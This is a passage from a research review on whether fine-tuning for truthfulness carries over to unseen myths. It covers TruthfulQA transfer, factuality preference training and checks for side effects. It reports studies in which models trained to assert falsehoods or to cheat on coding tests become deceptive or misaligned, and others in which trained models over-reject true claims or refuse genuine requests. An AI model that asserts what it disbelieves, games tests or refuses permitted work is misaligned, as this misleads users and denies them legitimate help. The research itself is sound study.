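| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human rating | BIG-bench, human rating |
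|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

Scores on TruthfulQA rose by 26 points when the researchers rated the answers themselves and by 35 points when an automatic judge did. The judge was a model fine-tuned on data from the TruthfulQA paper, so the human figure is safer to rely on. Both gains are large, and practice at answering questions doesn't explain them, because copies of the model trained on TriviaQA and MS MARCO did no better than the original.

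Truthfulness also improved on types of question left out of the training data. In separate runs, Joshi and colleagues withheld TruthfulQA's "misconceptions" category (104 questions), a group of specialised fields such as law, health and economics (283), or a group that included superstitions, conspiracies and stereotypes (104). In each run, truthfulness on the withheld questions rose nearly to the level of the model trained on all the categories.

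Fine-tuning on only 20% of the questions, roughly 150, worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%. Putting 20 examples in the prompt, without any training, also improved results substantially, but 10 examples did not.

The BIG-bench result is much weaker. A gain of 5.2 points on 83 questions is about four more truthful answers, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Training on false answers had a clear effect on BIG-bench, lowering truthfulness by more than 23 points. The gain from truthful training may be smaller because the model had less room to improve on BIG-bench. After that training, people rated 58 to 59% of the answers truthful on both sets, which may be about as much as this small model knew, and BIG-bench started much closer to that level.

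### The persona explanation

The facts a model learns about blood types don't help it answer a question about climate, so something other than facts must carry over. Joshi and colleagues propose that it is a persona, meaning a cluster of sources that write in similar ways and tend to be right, or wrong, about similar things. Encyclopedias and public health agencies might form one cluster, and conspiracy sites another. During pretraining, identifying the kind of source helps a model predict what comes next. Fine-tuning on truthful answers would then make the model write like a reliable source on every subject.

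A simple formula shows what this would do:

P(myth) = P(reliable) × P(myth | reliable) + P(unreliable) × P(myth | unreliable)

P(reliable) is the weight the model gives to reliable sources when it reads the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reliable sources repeat the knuckle myth 10% of the time and unreliable ones 90%. If P(reliable) is 25%, the model repeats the myth 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 90% = 70% of the time. Fine-tuning that raises P(reliable) to 95% would reduce this to 14%, even if the training data never mentioned knuckles.

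Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of a persona, meaning an inferred type of source, inside Alpaca. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations while it read a question, whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, better than chance. Something in the question therefore affects whether the answer will be true, but it could be a false assumption rather than a persona.

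### An artificial world of arithmetic

To control what the sources believed, Joshi and colleagues trained a small Transformer from scratch on equations in which each operator had a true meaning (say, addition) and a false one (say, subtraction). Each equation named the imaginary agent that produced it, and each agent had its own probability of using the true meaning of each operator.

In one version, two agents were reliable on all four operators and a third was unreliable on all of them. In the other, each of the three agents was reliable on only two operators, with little overlap between agents. Four more agents appeared in training with three of the operators, and the test measured how the model completed their equations with the fourth.

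When the data contained a consistently reliable group, the model extended the pattern, giving true answers for the new agent that had been reliable so far and false answers for the unreliable one. Without such a group, it showed no clear pattern and answered falsely even for the most reliable new agent. That agent most resembled one that used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

The model also seemed to compute both the true and the false answer before outputting one. For the most reliable new agent, probes recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false answer 79% of the time, compared with 46% and 24% for unrelated control answers. For the least reliable new agent, they recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning only has to change which answer the model outputs.

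Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a simpler version of the idea, which doesn't need sources. They suppose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear in a text after the claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

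They built training sequences of two statements each. With probability ρ both statements were true, and otherwise the second half of each was random. A model that ignores the first statement can give the right ending of the second a probability of at most about ρ, while a model that recognises the first as true can make it nearly certain. With many possible endings, this lowers the average prediction penalty by

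−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is greatest when half the sequences are true. A one-layer Transformer trained on such data first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, learned to separate true statements from false ones. These sequences have no writing style, so a model can form such a signal from content alone.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence that false claims cluster in real text, using news articles in which an event is labeled false if the article presents it as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is indirect evidence, because the labels don't show whether the article's own claims are false.

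The toy model also raises a concern about myths, because its "true" statements are the ones that occur most often for each subject. If a myth outnumbers its correction everywhere, a signal of this kind would mark the myth as true.

### Learning to say "no"

A simpler explanation for Joshi and colleagues' result is that Alpaca learned a habit of denial that suits TruthfulQA. They acknowledge that many of the questions contain false assumptions and that the right answer is often "no". A model could learn from the training questions to deny things and then score well on the test questions, even in fields the training questions didn't cover.

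In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well such habits predict whether an answer is true. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including its length, the amount of hedging, and the number of negative words. Classifying one answer at a time, without access to the question or any facts, it correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Accuracy fell to 62.5% when they removed the count of negative words, the most useful feature.

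According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones open with a negation. Choosing the answer that opens with a negation, and guessing when both or neither do, would be right about 60% of the time. But Alpaca had to write its own answers rather than choose between two, and a flat denial fits perhaps a quarter of the questions, some of which it already got right. Learning to open with "no" probably can't account for the whole 26-point gain, but it could easily account for some of it.

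The same habit could explain the results of training on false answers. A copy that learned to agree with whatever a question suggests would do badly on both TruthfulQA and BIG-bench, even if it had learned nothing about unreliable sources.

### Learning a sceptical style

Training could also raise Alpaca's truthfulness score by making its answers vaguer, without correcting any more misconceptions. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and Joshi and colleagues report how many answers were truthful but not how many were informative.

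Namjoo and colleagues tested whether style learned from TruthfulQA can mislead classifiers. They wrote 131 new questions about misconceptions. Each false answer had the features of a typical true one (an opening denial, hedging and more words), while the true answer was a bare statement. They then trained classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, using text representations from nine models, and had them pick the true answer to each new question. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing, and the one based on Llama 3.2 3B was correct only 26.7% of the time.

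On another 131 ordinary factual questions with naturally written answers, the nine classifiers scored between 53% and 68%. Even without a trap, little of what they learned from TruthfulQA helped them recognise true answers elsewhere. These were small classifiers trained on frozen models, and a fine-tuned model might learn better features. But the result shows why withholding whole categories of TruthfulQA isn't enough, since the same cues appear in all of them.

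### Revisions of the test

In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Several false options often paraphrase one another, so the odd one out is likely to be right. This flaw doesn't affect Joshi and colleagues' scores, because their models wrote free answers.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a response from the benchmark's creators, introduces a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar form. It reports that nearly all models did better with two options than with the original list, which suggests that they hadn't been using the extra options as clues.

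Models can still often pick the correct answer in the new version without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the questions and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on half of the answer pairs, and it chose correctly on 83% of the other half. Some of this accuracy probably reflects real knowledge, because an answer such as "water cannot be turned into wine" is recognisably true without the question. Chandak and colleagues recommend hiding the options, letting the model answer freely, and having another model compare its answer with a reference.

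Namjoo and colleagues instead removed the pairs that most gave away the correct answer, leaving 476 of 790. Their six-feature classifier scored 52.2% on the rest. Classifiers trained on the smaller set did better on the questions with misleading style, although the one based on Llama 3.2 3B reached only 45%. Repeating Joshi and colleagues' experiment on this set, while keeping all questions about the same myth on one side of the split, would be a much fairer test of transfer.

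### Truths the model already held

Fine-tuning may also have helped Alpaca express truths it had learned in pretraining. Joshi and colleagues needed only about 150 questions, and they trained only small added weights in the part of the attention layers that determines which words the model attends to. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only attention layers, their model learned about 1% of the new facts. The corrections that Alpaca gave to unseen questions were therefore almost certainly in its weights already.

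This is compatible with the persona explanation, in which one change could bring out many known truths at once, and with the simpler view that training on questions with tempting false answers teaches a model to avoid the most familiar answer. The TriviaQA and MS MARCO results fit both, since those questions rarely have a popular wrong answer. The arithmetic experiment shows that a small network can use a persona, but the evidence that Alpaca did so is weak.

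### Evidence from newer models

The clearest results on training with false answers come from recent models. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking or sports. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions in the same field, and these were about as wrong as the training answers. As in the arithmetic experiment, the model could still pick out the truth while stating something else. When it had to choose between options, it gave the true answer a higher probability.

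The training also affected answers to 50 neutral questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured the model's activations along eight persona vectors, directions associated with particular traits, and found the largest shifts towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. Models trained on correct answers served as controls. These findings support the idea that training on falsehoods changes a general tendency. They don't show that training on truths has an equally broad opposite effect, and a model that disbelieves its training answers differs from one that believes a myth.

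*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* describes a similar spread in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate a student's misconception but also made errors on problems where the misconception didn't apply. Also training it on correct solutions to such problems largely fixed this without stopping it from imitating the misconception. Hu and colleagues' replay of general questions reduced false alarms in much the same way.

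The best recent evidence on whether training toward truthfulness carries over is a comparison rather than an experiment. TruthfulQA's creators report that post-trained models score well above raw models of similar general ability, and they attribute this to a "truthful orientation" that post-training adds to a model's background knowledge. The comparison can't show how far that orientation extends to myths not covered in post-training, because developers may have used TruthfulQA or similar questions at that stage.

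### Factuality preferences outside their field

Preference training usually starts from biographies or other factual writing, so its effect on myths depends entirely on transfer. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, both already assistants, on about 2,700 pairs of biographies ranked by FActScore. They compared DPO with four related methods and tested the models on four tasks:

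- 44 new biographies
- 100 open-ended questions, such as a request to explain a company and its industry
- 986 questions with false premises, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize)
- 946 short factual questions, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child

Scores for the writing tasks are the percentage of supported claims, and scores for the other tasks are accuracy. The rows marked "with single facts" include a remedy described below.

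| Model | Biographies | Open-ended | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | 82.1% | 60.4% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, DPO | 87.4% | 62.4% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2, DPO with single facts | 88.1% | 63.7% | 39.0% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3, before | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3, DPO | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3, DPO with single facts | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% |

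With DPO, both models improved on biographies and slightly on open-ended questions, but got worse on short questions. The questions with false premises are the most relevant to myths, and on those one model improved while Llama 3 lost 27 points with DPO and almost 36 with another method, RSO. Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO raised scores on biographies after training on other topics, but that is also a shift from one kind of factual writing to another.

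Yuan and colleagues considered two causes. The training might change the model too little outside biographies (under-alignment), or it might teach irrelevant habits that spread too far (over-alignment). To find out which, they had the trained model write an answer, then gave the original model the same preceding text at each token. They counted a token as shifted if the original model ranked it lower than the trained model did. Llama 2 had less than a third as many shifted tokens on open-ended questions as on biographies, so they concluded that the problem was mainly under-alignment.

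That fits the small gains on open-ended questions, but it doesn't explain Llama 3's losses, because a model whose behaviour barely changes can't lose 27 points. Every training prompt asked for a biography of a real, famous person, so none contained a false premise to reject. Llama 3 may therefore have become more likely to accept whatever a prompt assumes, which would be over-alignment. A token comparison on the false-premise questions themselves could settle this.

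### Adding preferences about single facts

Their remedy adds preference pairs about single facts:

1. Split the training biographies into atomic claims.
2. Ask the model several times whether each claim is true.
3. Keep only the claims on which its answers disagree.
4. Pair a correct verdict with an incorrect one, and train on these pairs together with the biographies.

This added 2,063 pairs for each model. It recovered 11 of the 27 points that Llama 3 had lost with DPO, and other methods gained more. With KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, accuracy on false premises rose from 65.9% to 96.8%. Accuracy on the short questions also rose, from 74.0% to 77.4%, so the model hadn't simply learned to reject everything.

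Pairs made from trivia questions about the same celebrities helped with short questions, but they usually helped less with questions containing false premises, or made the answers worse. The benefit may therefore come from practice at judging whether a statement is true. As the number of biography pairs grew, scores on biographies and open-ended questions soon levelled off, and accuracy on short questions fell sharply.

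Step 3 is a serious limit for myths. It would keep a claim about knuckle cracking if the model sometimes judged it correctly, but drop the brain myth if the model always judged it true.

### Preference training under domain shift

A broader study, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), suggests that it is better to collect training data in the target domain than to rely on transfer from another. The study covered summarising, helpfulness and safety but not factuality, so its results apply to myths only by analogy. In the summarising test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. A judge model compared each summary with a reference summary, and the table shows how often the judge chose Llama's.

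| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Supervised and DPO, Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Supervised and GRPO, Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Supervised and DPO, news with a teacher's answers | 95.8% | 78.5% |

DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, and both did much better than supervised training alone. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training field, because its score drops by 32 points from Reddit posts to news, while GRPO's drops by only 4. But DPO's drop is larger because it scored much higher on Reddit posts. A developer who cares about unseen fields should compare the scores in those fields, because a model that does poorly everywhere can also have a small drop.

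In the last row, a larger teacher model wrote the preferred summary of each news article. When the teacher summarized Reddit posts instead, the score on news was only 62.9%, so most of the benefit came from training on news. A tenth of the news data worked almost as well as all of it. But the summaries became less varied, and those of unrelated articles began to follow the same template, often opening with "The article discusses".

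A similar approach to myths would spread a modest number of corrections across many fields. The teacher's answers would need checking against sources, because a teacher that has learned a myth would repeat it in the preferred answers.

### Why a truthful manner cannot supply a missing fact

The evidence is strongest for transfer to new myths of a similar kind. Joshi and colleagues found a 26-point gain by human rating, although some of it may come from patterns in TruthfulQA. Transfer to new wordings is likely when the training text is varied, since models that Slocum and colleagues taught facts through documents could use those facts to answer questions. Evidence for transfer to new fields is mixed. Training carried over between TruthfulQA's categories but barely improved answers to BIG-bench's misconceptions. The evidence is weakest for transfer to new tasks. Training on biographies made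 Llama 3 worse at spotting false premises, and GPT-5.1, without any such training, corrected most false premises when they stood alone but few inside a routine task.

All of this transfer depends on what the model already knows. In the arithmetic experiment, the reliable agents in the training data had used the true meaning of the fourth operator many times, so the model only had to learn to apply that meaning for a new agent. Joshi and colleagues therefore expect no transfer where the pretraining text contains no truthful statements.

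The persona formula gives the same result. If even reliable sources repeat a myth 80% of the time, and unreliable ones 95%, raising the weight on reliable sources from 25% to 95% lowers the model's rate of repeating the myth only from 91% to 81%. If no source states the correction, changing the weight does not change how often the model gives it.

A model can learn to reject a false claim without knowing the correct one. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to correct false information in a prompt at the first step of its reasoning. Its accuracy on such prompts rose from 85.6% to 95.7%, close to the 98.0% it scored when the prompt contained no false information. It attempted a correction every time, but even with explicit instructions to correct errors, only about 80% of its corrections were factual. Those false claims were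 in the prompt, where the model could examine them. With a learned myth, a model that has learned to sound truthful but lacks the fact might deny that we use 10% of our brains and then say that we use 20%.

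## Checking the trained model for side effects

A trained model can reject many more myths without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. In the worked example below, it rejects 60 more false claims but also 50 more true ones. A developer should compare the trained model with the original on more than myths, using the same prompts and settings for both.

| Side effect | Measure | Warning sign |
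|---|---|---|
| Over-rejection | Share of false claims rejected, and share of true claims accepted | The model rejects more of both |
| Fewer correct claims | Relevant, supported claims per answer, and the share of claims with support | The share rises while the number falls |
| Lost facts | Questions the original model answers reliably, some of them close to the corrected myths | Losses clearly outnumber gains |
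| Worse calibration | Expected calibration error, and the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence | Either one rises |
| Corrections that fail in use | Of the myths the model corrects when asked directly, the share it repeats in a rephrased question or a task | The share stays high after training |
| Misaligned behaviour | Harmful or deceptive replies to unrelated questions | The rate rises above the original model's |

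### Rejecting true claims

Suppose a developer tests both models on 200 false and 200 true claims. The rates for false claims are close to the averages in the vaccine experiment by Raza and colleagues, who reported no test on true claims. The figures for true claims are invented.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 92 (46%) | 152 (76%) |
| True claims rejected | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) |
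| Balanced accuracy | 70.5% | 73% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false claims rejected and the share of true claims accepted. A model that rejects every claim scores 50%. In this example, rejection of false claims rises by 30 points, but balanced accuracy rises by only 2.5 points. That gain could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points if the two sets of results are independent.

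The trained model could easily do worse in everyday use, where most claims are true. If 13% of claims are false, roughly the share of false premises that Wang and colleagues found in real user questions, training lowers overall accuracy from 89% to 71%. The trained model makes fewer mistakes than the original only when more than about 45% of claims are false. Some developers may accept this trade-off, for example if missing a dangerous medical myth is much worse than doubting a true claim.

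Balanced accuracy can also rise when a model has become worse at telling claims apart. Suppose the model scores how false each claim seems and rejects those above a threshold, and the scores for true and false claims form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of false claims rejected) − z(share of true claims rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, d′ falls from 1.54 to 1.23, which corresponds to a drop in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.81. If the original model had simply lowered its threshold until it rejected 30% of true claims, it would have rejected about 85% of the false ones. The trained model rejects only 76%. A developer can check for this by recording the probability the model gives to "false" for each claim and computing the AUROC directly.

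*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in this way when testing warnings and other prompts meant to protect models from misinformation. Llama 3.1 8B became about as sceptical after an unrelated message as after examples of misinformation, and neither changed its AUROC by more than 0.005. A general instruction to be sceptical raised GPT-OSS 20B's AUROC from 0.726 to 0.821, but it also lowered the model's average credibility rating for genuine messages from 6.43 to 5.82 on a seven-point scale. These AUROCs are a poor guide to fact-checking ability, because an audit of 150 of the supposedly misleading messages found none that was verifiably false.

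People can react in a similar way. In survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues found that common measures such as fact-checks also made people more sceptical of accurate information (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). However, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that teaching people the strategies behind misinformation made them doubt false claims more without making them doubt true ones more.

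### Refusing genuine requests

How credible a model rates a message doesn't reliably predict whether the model will act on it. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility, then received a request to act on it and simulated tools for doing so. Even when the models rated a notice 3 or lower out of 7, they carried out the harmful action in 27 to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Leaving out the rating question raised the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average.

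The same could happen with myths. If a tester asks whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis and then requests a leaflet for pianists in the same conversation, the result may overstate how well the correction works, so the leaflet request should come in a new one.

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. The target answer was a refusal for each false notice and the requested action for each genuine one. They trained a control version on genuine notices only. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. The results for the trained models are averages over three runs.

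| Model and test | Attacks acted on: original | Attacks: genuine-only training | Attacks: training on both | Genuine requests done: genuine-only training | Genuine requests: training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
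| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Training on both genuine and fake notices greatly reduced harmful actions when the models rated the message first, but Gemma then failed to carry out about one in six genuine requests. When the models weren't asked for a rating, they completed nearly all genuine requests, but the protection was much weaker, and for Llama it varied widely between runs. Training on genuine notices alone made both models more likely to act on attacks, so a set of corrections needs to include false premises as well as sound ones.

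These figures measure only what the fine-tuned models did. Kanaan and colleagues don't report those models' credibility ratings, so we can't tell how far the models trusted genuine messages. In their experiments with prompts, a short warning about fraud cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the model's completion of genuine requests from 89% to 48%.

The training may have taught the model to distrust an urgent tone more than to judge whether a notice is true. In the study's one full example, the false notice warns students that they will lose financial aid unless they reapply by 5 PM, while the genuine one calmly announces a volunteer fair. If the other pairs are similar, a genuine notice with an urgent deadline would be a harder and fairer test. Many of the notices also describe invented local events that no model could know about, so the study is better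 evidence about caution than about correcting learned misconceptions.

### Counting correct claims

For longer answers, a developer needs to measure both the number of supported claims and precision, the share of claims that are supported. Suppose a model made 20 claims per answer before fine-tuning, with 14 supported, and makes 8 afterward, with 7 supported. Precision has risen from 70% to 88%, but the reader gets half as many supported claims.

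In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this when they retrained a model with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The original study reported gains in both. The rerun used only a tenth as much training, so it doesn't refute that result.

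They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published factuality methods and tested the results on the same questions. With two exceptions on long answers, no method significantly beat the original model. Two of them lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 25 and 18 points. The method with the larger drop had trained on very short reference answers and tended to reduce long answers to a single word, which leaves little room to correct a myth. So even if factuality training has improved a model's biographies, developers should also test the model on misconceptions.

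Two common ways of scoring can hide these losses. The first counts any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. The second ignores refusals. One published model's score rose from 2.00% to 5.71% on a set of short factual questions, but the model declined to answer most of them.

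Plotting informativeness against factuality makes the trade-off between them easier to see. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) does this for a model whose users can request a given level of factual accuracy. A good training method makes answers more informative at the same level of accuracy. A method that only makes answers shorter and safer has just made the model more cautious, which a prompt might also have done.

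### Checking known facts

Training a model on a correction can disturb other facts that it represents in a similar way, so the test needs to include questions about related subjects. For the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, these could cover the brain's weight, its energy use and the functions of its main regions. Questions about unrelated subjects can show whether any damage has spread further.

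If the developer chooses questions because the original model got them right, the trained model will get a few wrong just by chance. To allow for this, both models should answer the whole set with fresh samples. The developer then counts the questions that only the original model gets right and those that only the trained model gets right. If the counts are 30 and 12, a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

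A broad knowledge test such as MMLU can miss side effects, so it isn't a substitute for testing for them directly. In the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues described below, MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's on the two facts they checked, even for a version that had started giving misaligned replies.

### Checking confidence

Calibration needs checking after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, because preference training seems to harm it more. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared methods on Qwen3 4B with identical data and found that supervised fine-tuning kept confidence well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Its DPO pairs were unusual because the rejected answer to each trivia question was blank. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the same pattern in Mistral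 7B, where the raw model and the supervised version were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO.

*The Alignment Paradox* reports an expected calibration error of 0.018 for the raw Llama 3.1 8B and 0.262 for the post-trained version, on about 22,000 trivia questions. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 38 to 596. Across five pairs of models, post-training multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35.

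DPO can keep widening the gap between the two answers in a pair because its loss never reaches zero. When the same team trained Mistral 7B with DPO for several passes over the data, limiting the gap reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

For myths, the number of confident errors is more useful than the average calibration error, because a few myths stated with near certainty barely change an average over thousands of questions. The count should also include true claims that the model now labels false with high confidence.

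### Corrections that fail in use

A correction should hold when the question is reworded. If a model passes each of ten wordings of a question 95% of the time, and the results are independent, it passes all ten for only about 60% of myths. A developer should report both the average score and the share of myths for which the model passes every wording, because the first can be high when the second is much lower.

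Chen and colleagues, in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, provide a useful measure for myths inside tasks:

suppression rate = (false claims corrected alone but accepted in a task) / (false claims corrected alone)

The rate was 90% for GPT-5.1, 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The measure includes only claims the model had corrected, so it separates a failure to use a correction from a failure to learn it.

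Training on more facts probably won't fix a high suppression rate. Chen and colleagues examined 134 claims that Qwen3.5 9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they appeared within a task. The false words had about the same surprisal in both cases, which suggests that the model still detected the error. Adding a vector to its activations during use to steer it towards correcting raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. For a fine-tuned model, the natural remedy is more training examples with myths inside tasks.

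### Measuring how deeply a model believes a correction

Repeating a correction shows that a model has learned the words. To test whether it also uses the claim as knowledge, Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth. They used false facts, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, but the same tests can work for true corrections:

- Generality: does the model apply the claim where nobody mentions it? They asked for oven software, bakery safety rules and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. For the brain myth, a developer could ask what share of strokes should cause no symptoms because they hit unused tissue.
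- Robustness: does the claim survive a challenge? They told the model that its recent training had been false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the implanted fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. A corrected model shouldn't return to the myth under this kind of pressure.
- Internal representation: do the model's activations treat the claim like other true statements?

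Instructing a model to believe a false fact changed its behaviour in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the belief when challenged. Editing the weights to change single facts did poorly on most tests. Training on many varied documents worked best, except for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

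A truth probe tests the third property. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses the simplest kind, which subtracts the average activations for known false statements from the average for known true ones. The difference is a direction w, and a statement with activations x gets the score σ(w · x), where σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a corrected myth, the correction should score high and the myth low.

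Slocum and colleagues used a similar probe, trained on 200 statements unrelated to the implanted facts. For most facts the model had learned from documents, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false. The results were similar for facts the model had only read in a prompt, even though the model often abandoned those when challenged. A good probe score alone therefore doesn't show that the model will keep to a fact under challenge.

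A stricter probe, trained on examples of implanted facts to distinguish them from genuine ones, identified most implanted facts but missed the most plausible ones. Even when a probe succeeds, this doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted fact, because the probe may be detecting some other trace of the training documents.

Developers can also use probes to check for damage to other knowledge. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured the gap between Llama 3 8B's average probe scores for simple true and false statements. The gap was 0.88 before training and 0.67 to 0.78 after training on one of three absurd false facts. Training on ordinary conversations barely changed it, but training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75, so a smaller gap isn't proof that the training data was false. A developer needs a control model trained on similar material without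 the corrections.

A model can pass the behavioural tests and still keep an old association. Learning to cheat on coding tests, for example, can make a model behave badly in other ways too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) first trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. Its answers then treated cheating as acceptable in direct questions, related tasks and debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models not trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

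Documents did steer later training as intended when they created a new association instead of overriding an old one. Correcting a myth also overrides an old association. An attitude to cheating is quite different from a fact about knuckles, but it would still be sensible to repeat the myth tests after any later round of training.

### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

*Knowingly Wrong* gives another reason to test what a model believes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6 27B on each level. They then asked each copy unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive tendencies.

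In mathematics, 4% of replies were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, copies trained on answers the original model found less believable became more misaligned, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The least believable answers were also the most wrong, so this experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from that of bizarre training data.

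A second experiment changed one fact at a time. The team chose 12 facts that were firmly established in the model, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and created two sets of false answers about each. For the first set, a prompt instructed the model to answer according to a false claim about the fact and never acknowledge that the claim was false. For the second, the prompt described a coherent world in which the claim was true, including its consequences. The team removed these prompts before training, leaving only ordinary questions and answers.

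After training, the models stated the false fact when asked new questions, but they differed in how far they still represented the true one. The team measured this with a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of implanted false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated statements

A high value for surviving belief means the model still represents the original fact as true while saying the opposite. With the first set of answers, surviving belief had a correlation of 0.96 with misaligned replies on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. The 0.96 figure excludes a fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict.

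The coherent account caused less misalignment than the instruction to assert the claim for all 12 facts on one set of test questions. On the other set, it caused less for 11 facts, and the two methods tied on a fact about mitochondria. For some facts the difference was tiny. Most models trained on the coherent account came to represent the false fact as true, which fits the idea that misalignment comes from training a model to assert claims it represents as false.

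The coherent account caused less misalignment even at the same level of surviving belief, so belief may not explain the whole difference. The other answers came from a model instructed to deceive, and some trace of that may have remained in the text. A simple word-counting classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time, although its accuracy fell to about 60% on facts it hadn't seen.

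Screening the data for harmful content didn't reveal the misalignment, which showed up only in tests of the trained model. Two automatic filters flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any of the single-fact datasets they checked, compared with at least 76% of deliberately bad medical and financial advice. Persona vectors, which track traits such as dishonesty in a model's activations, could be used to detect that the data was false but not to predict which version of the data would do more harm.

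### Explaining corrections and testing belief

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that true updates carry the same risk when they contradict what the model has learned, because the model can't distinguish them from falsehoods. Their experiments implanted only false facts, so applying the result to true corrections is an inference. They also used only supervised fine-tuning on a small set of added weights, in Qwen and Gemma models, and didn't test DPO.

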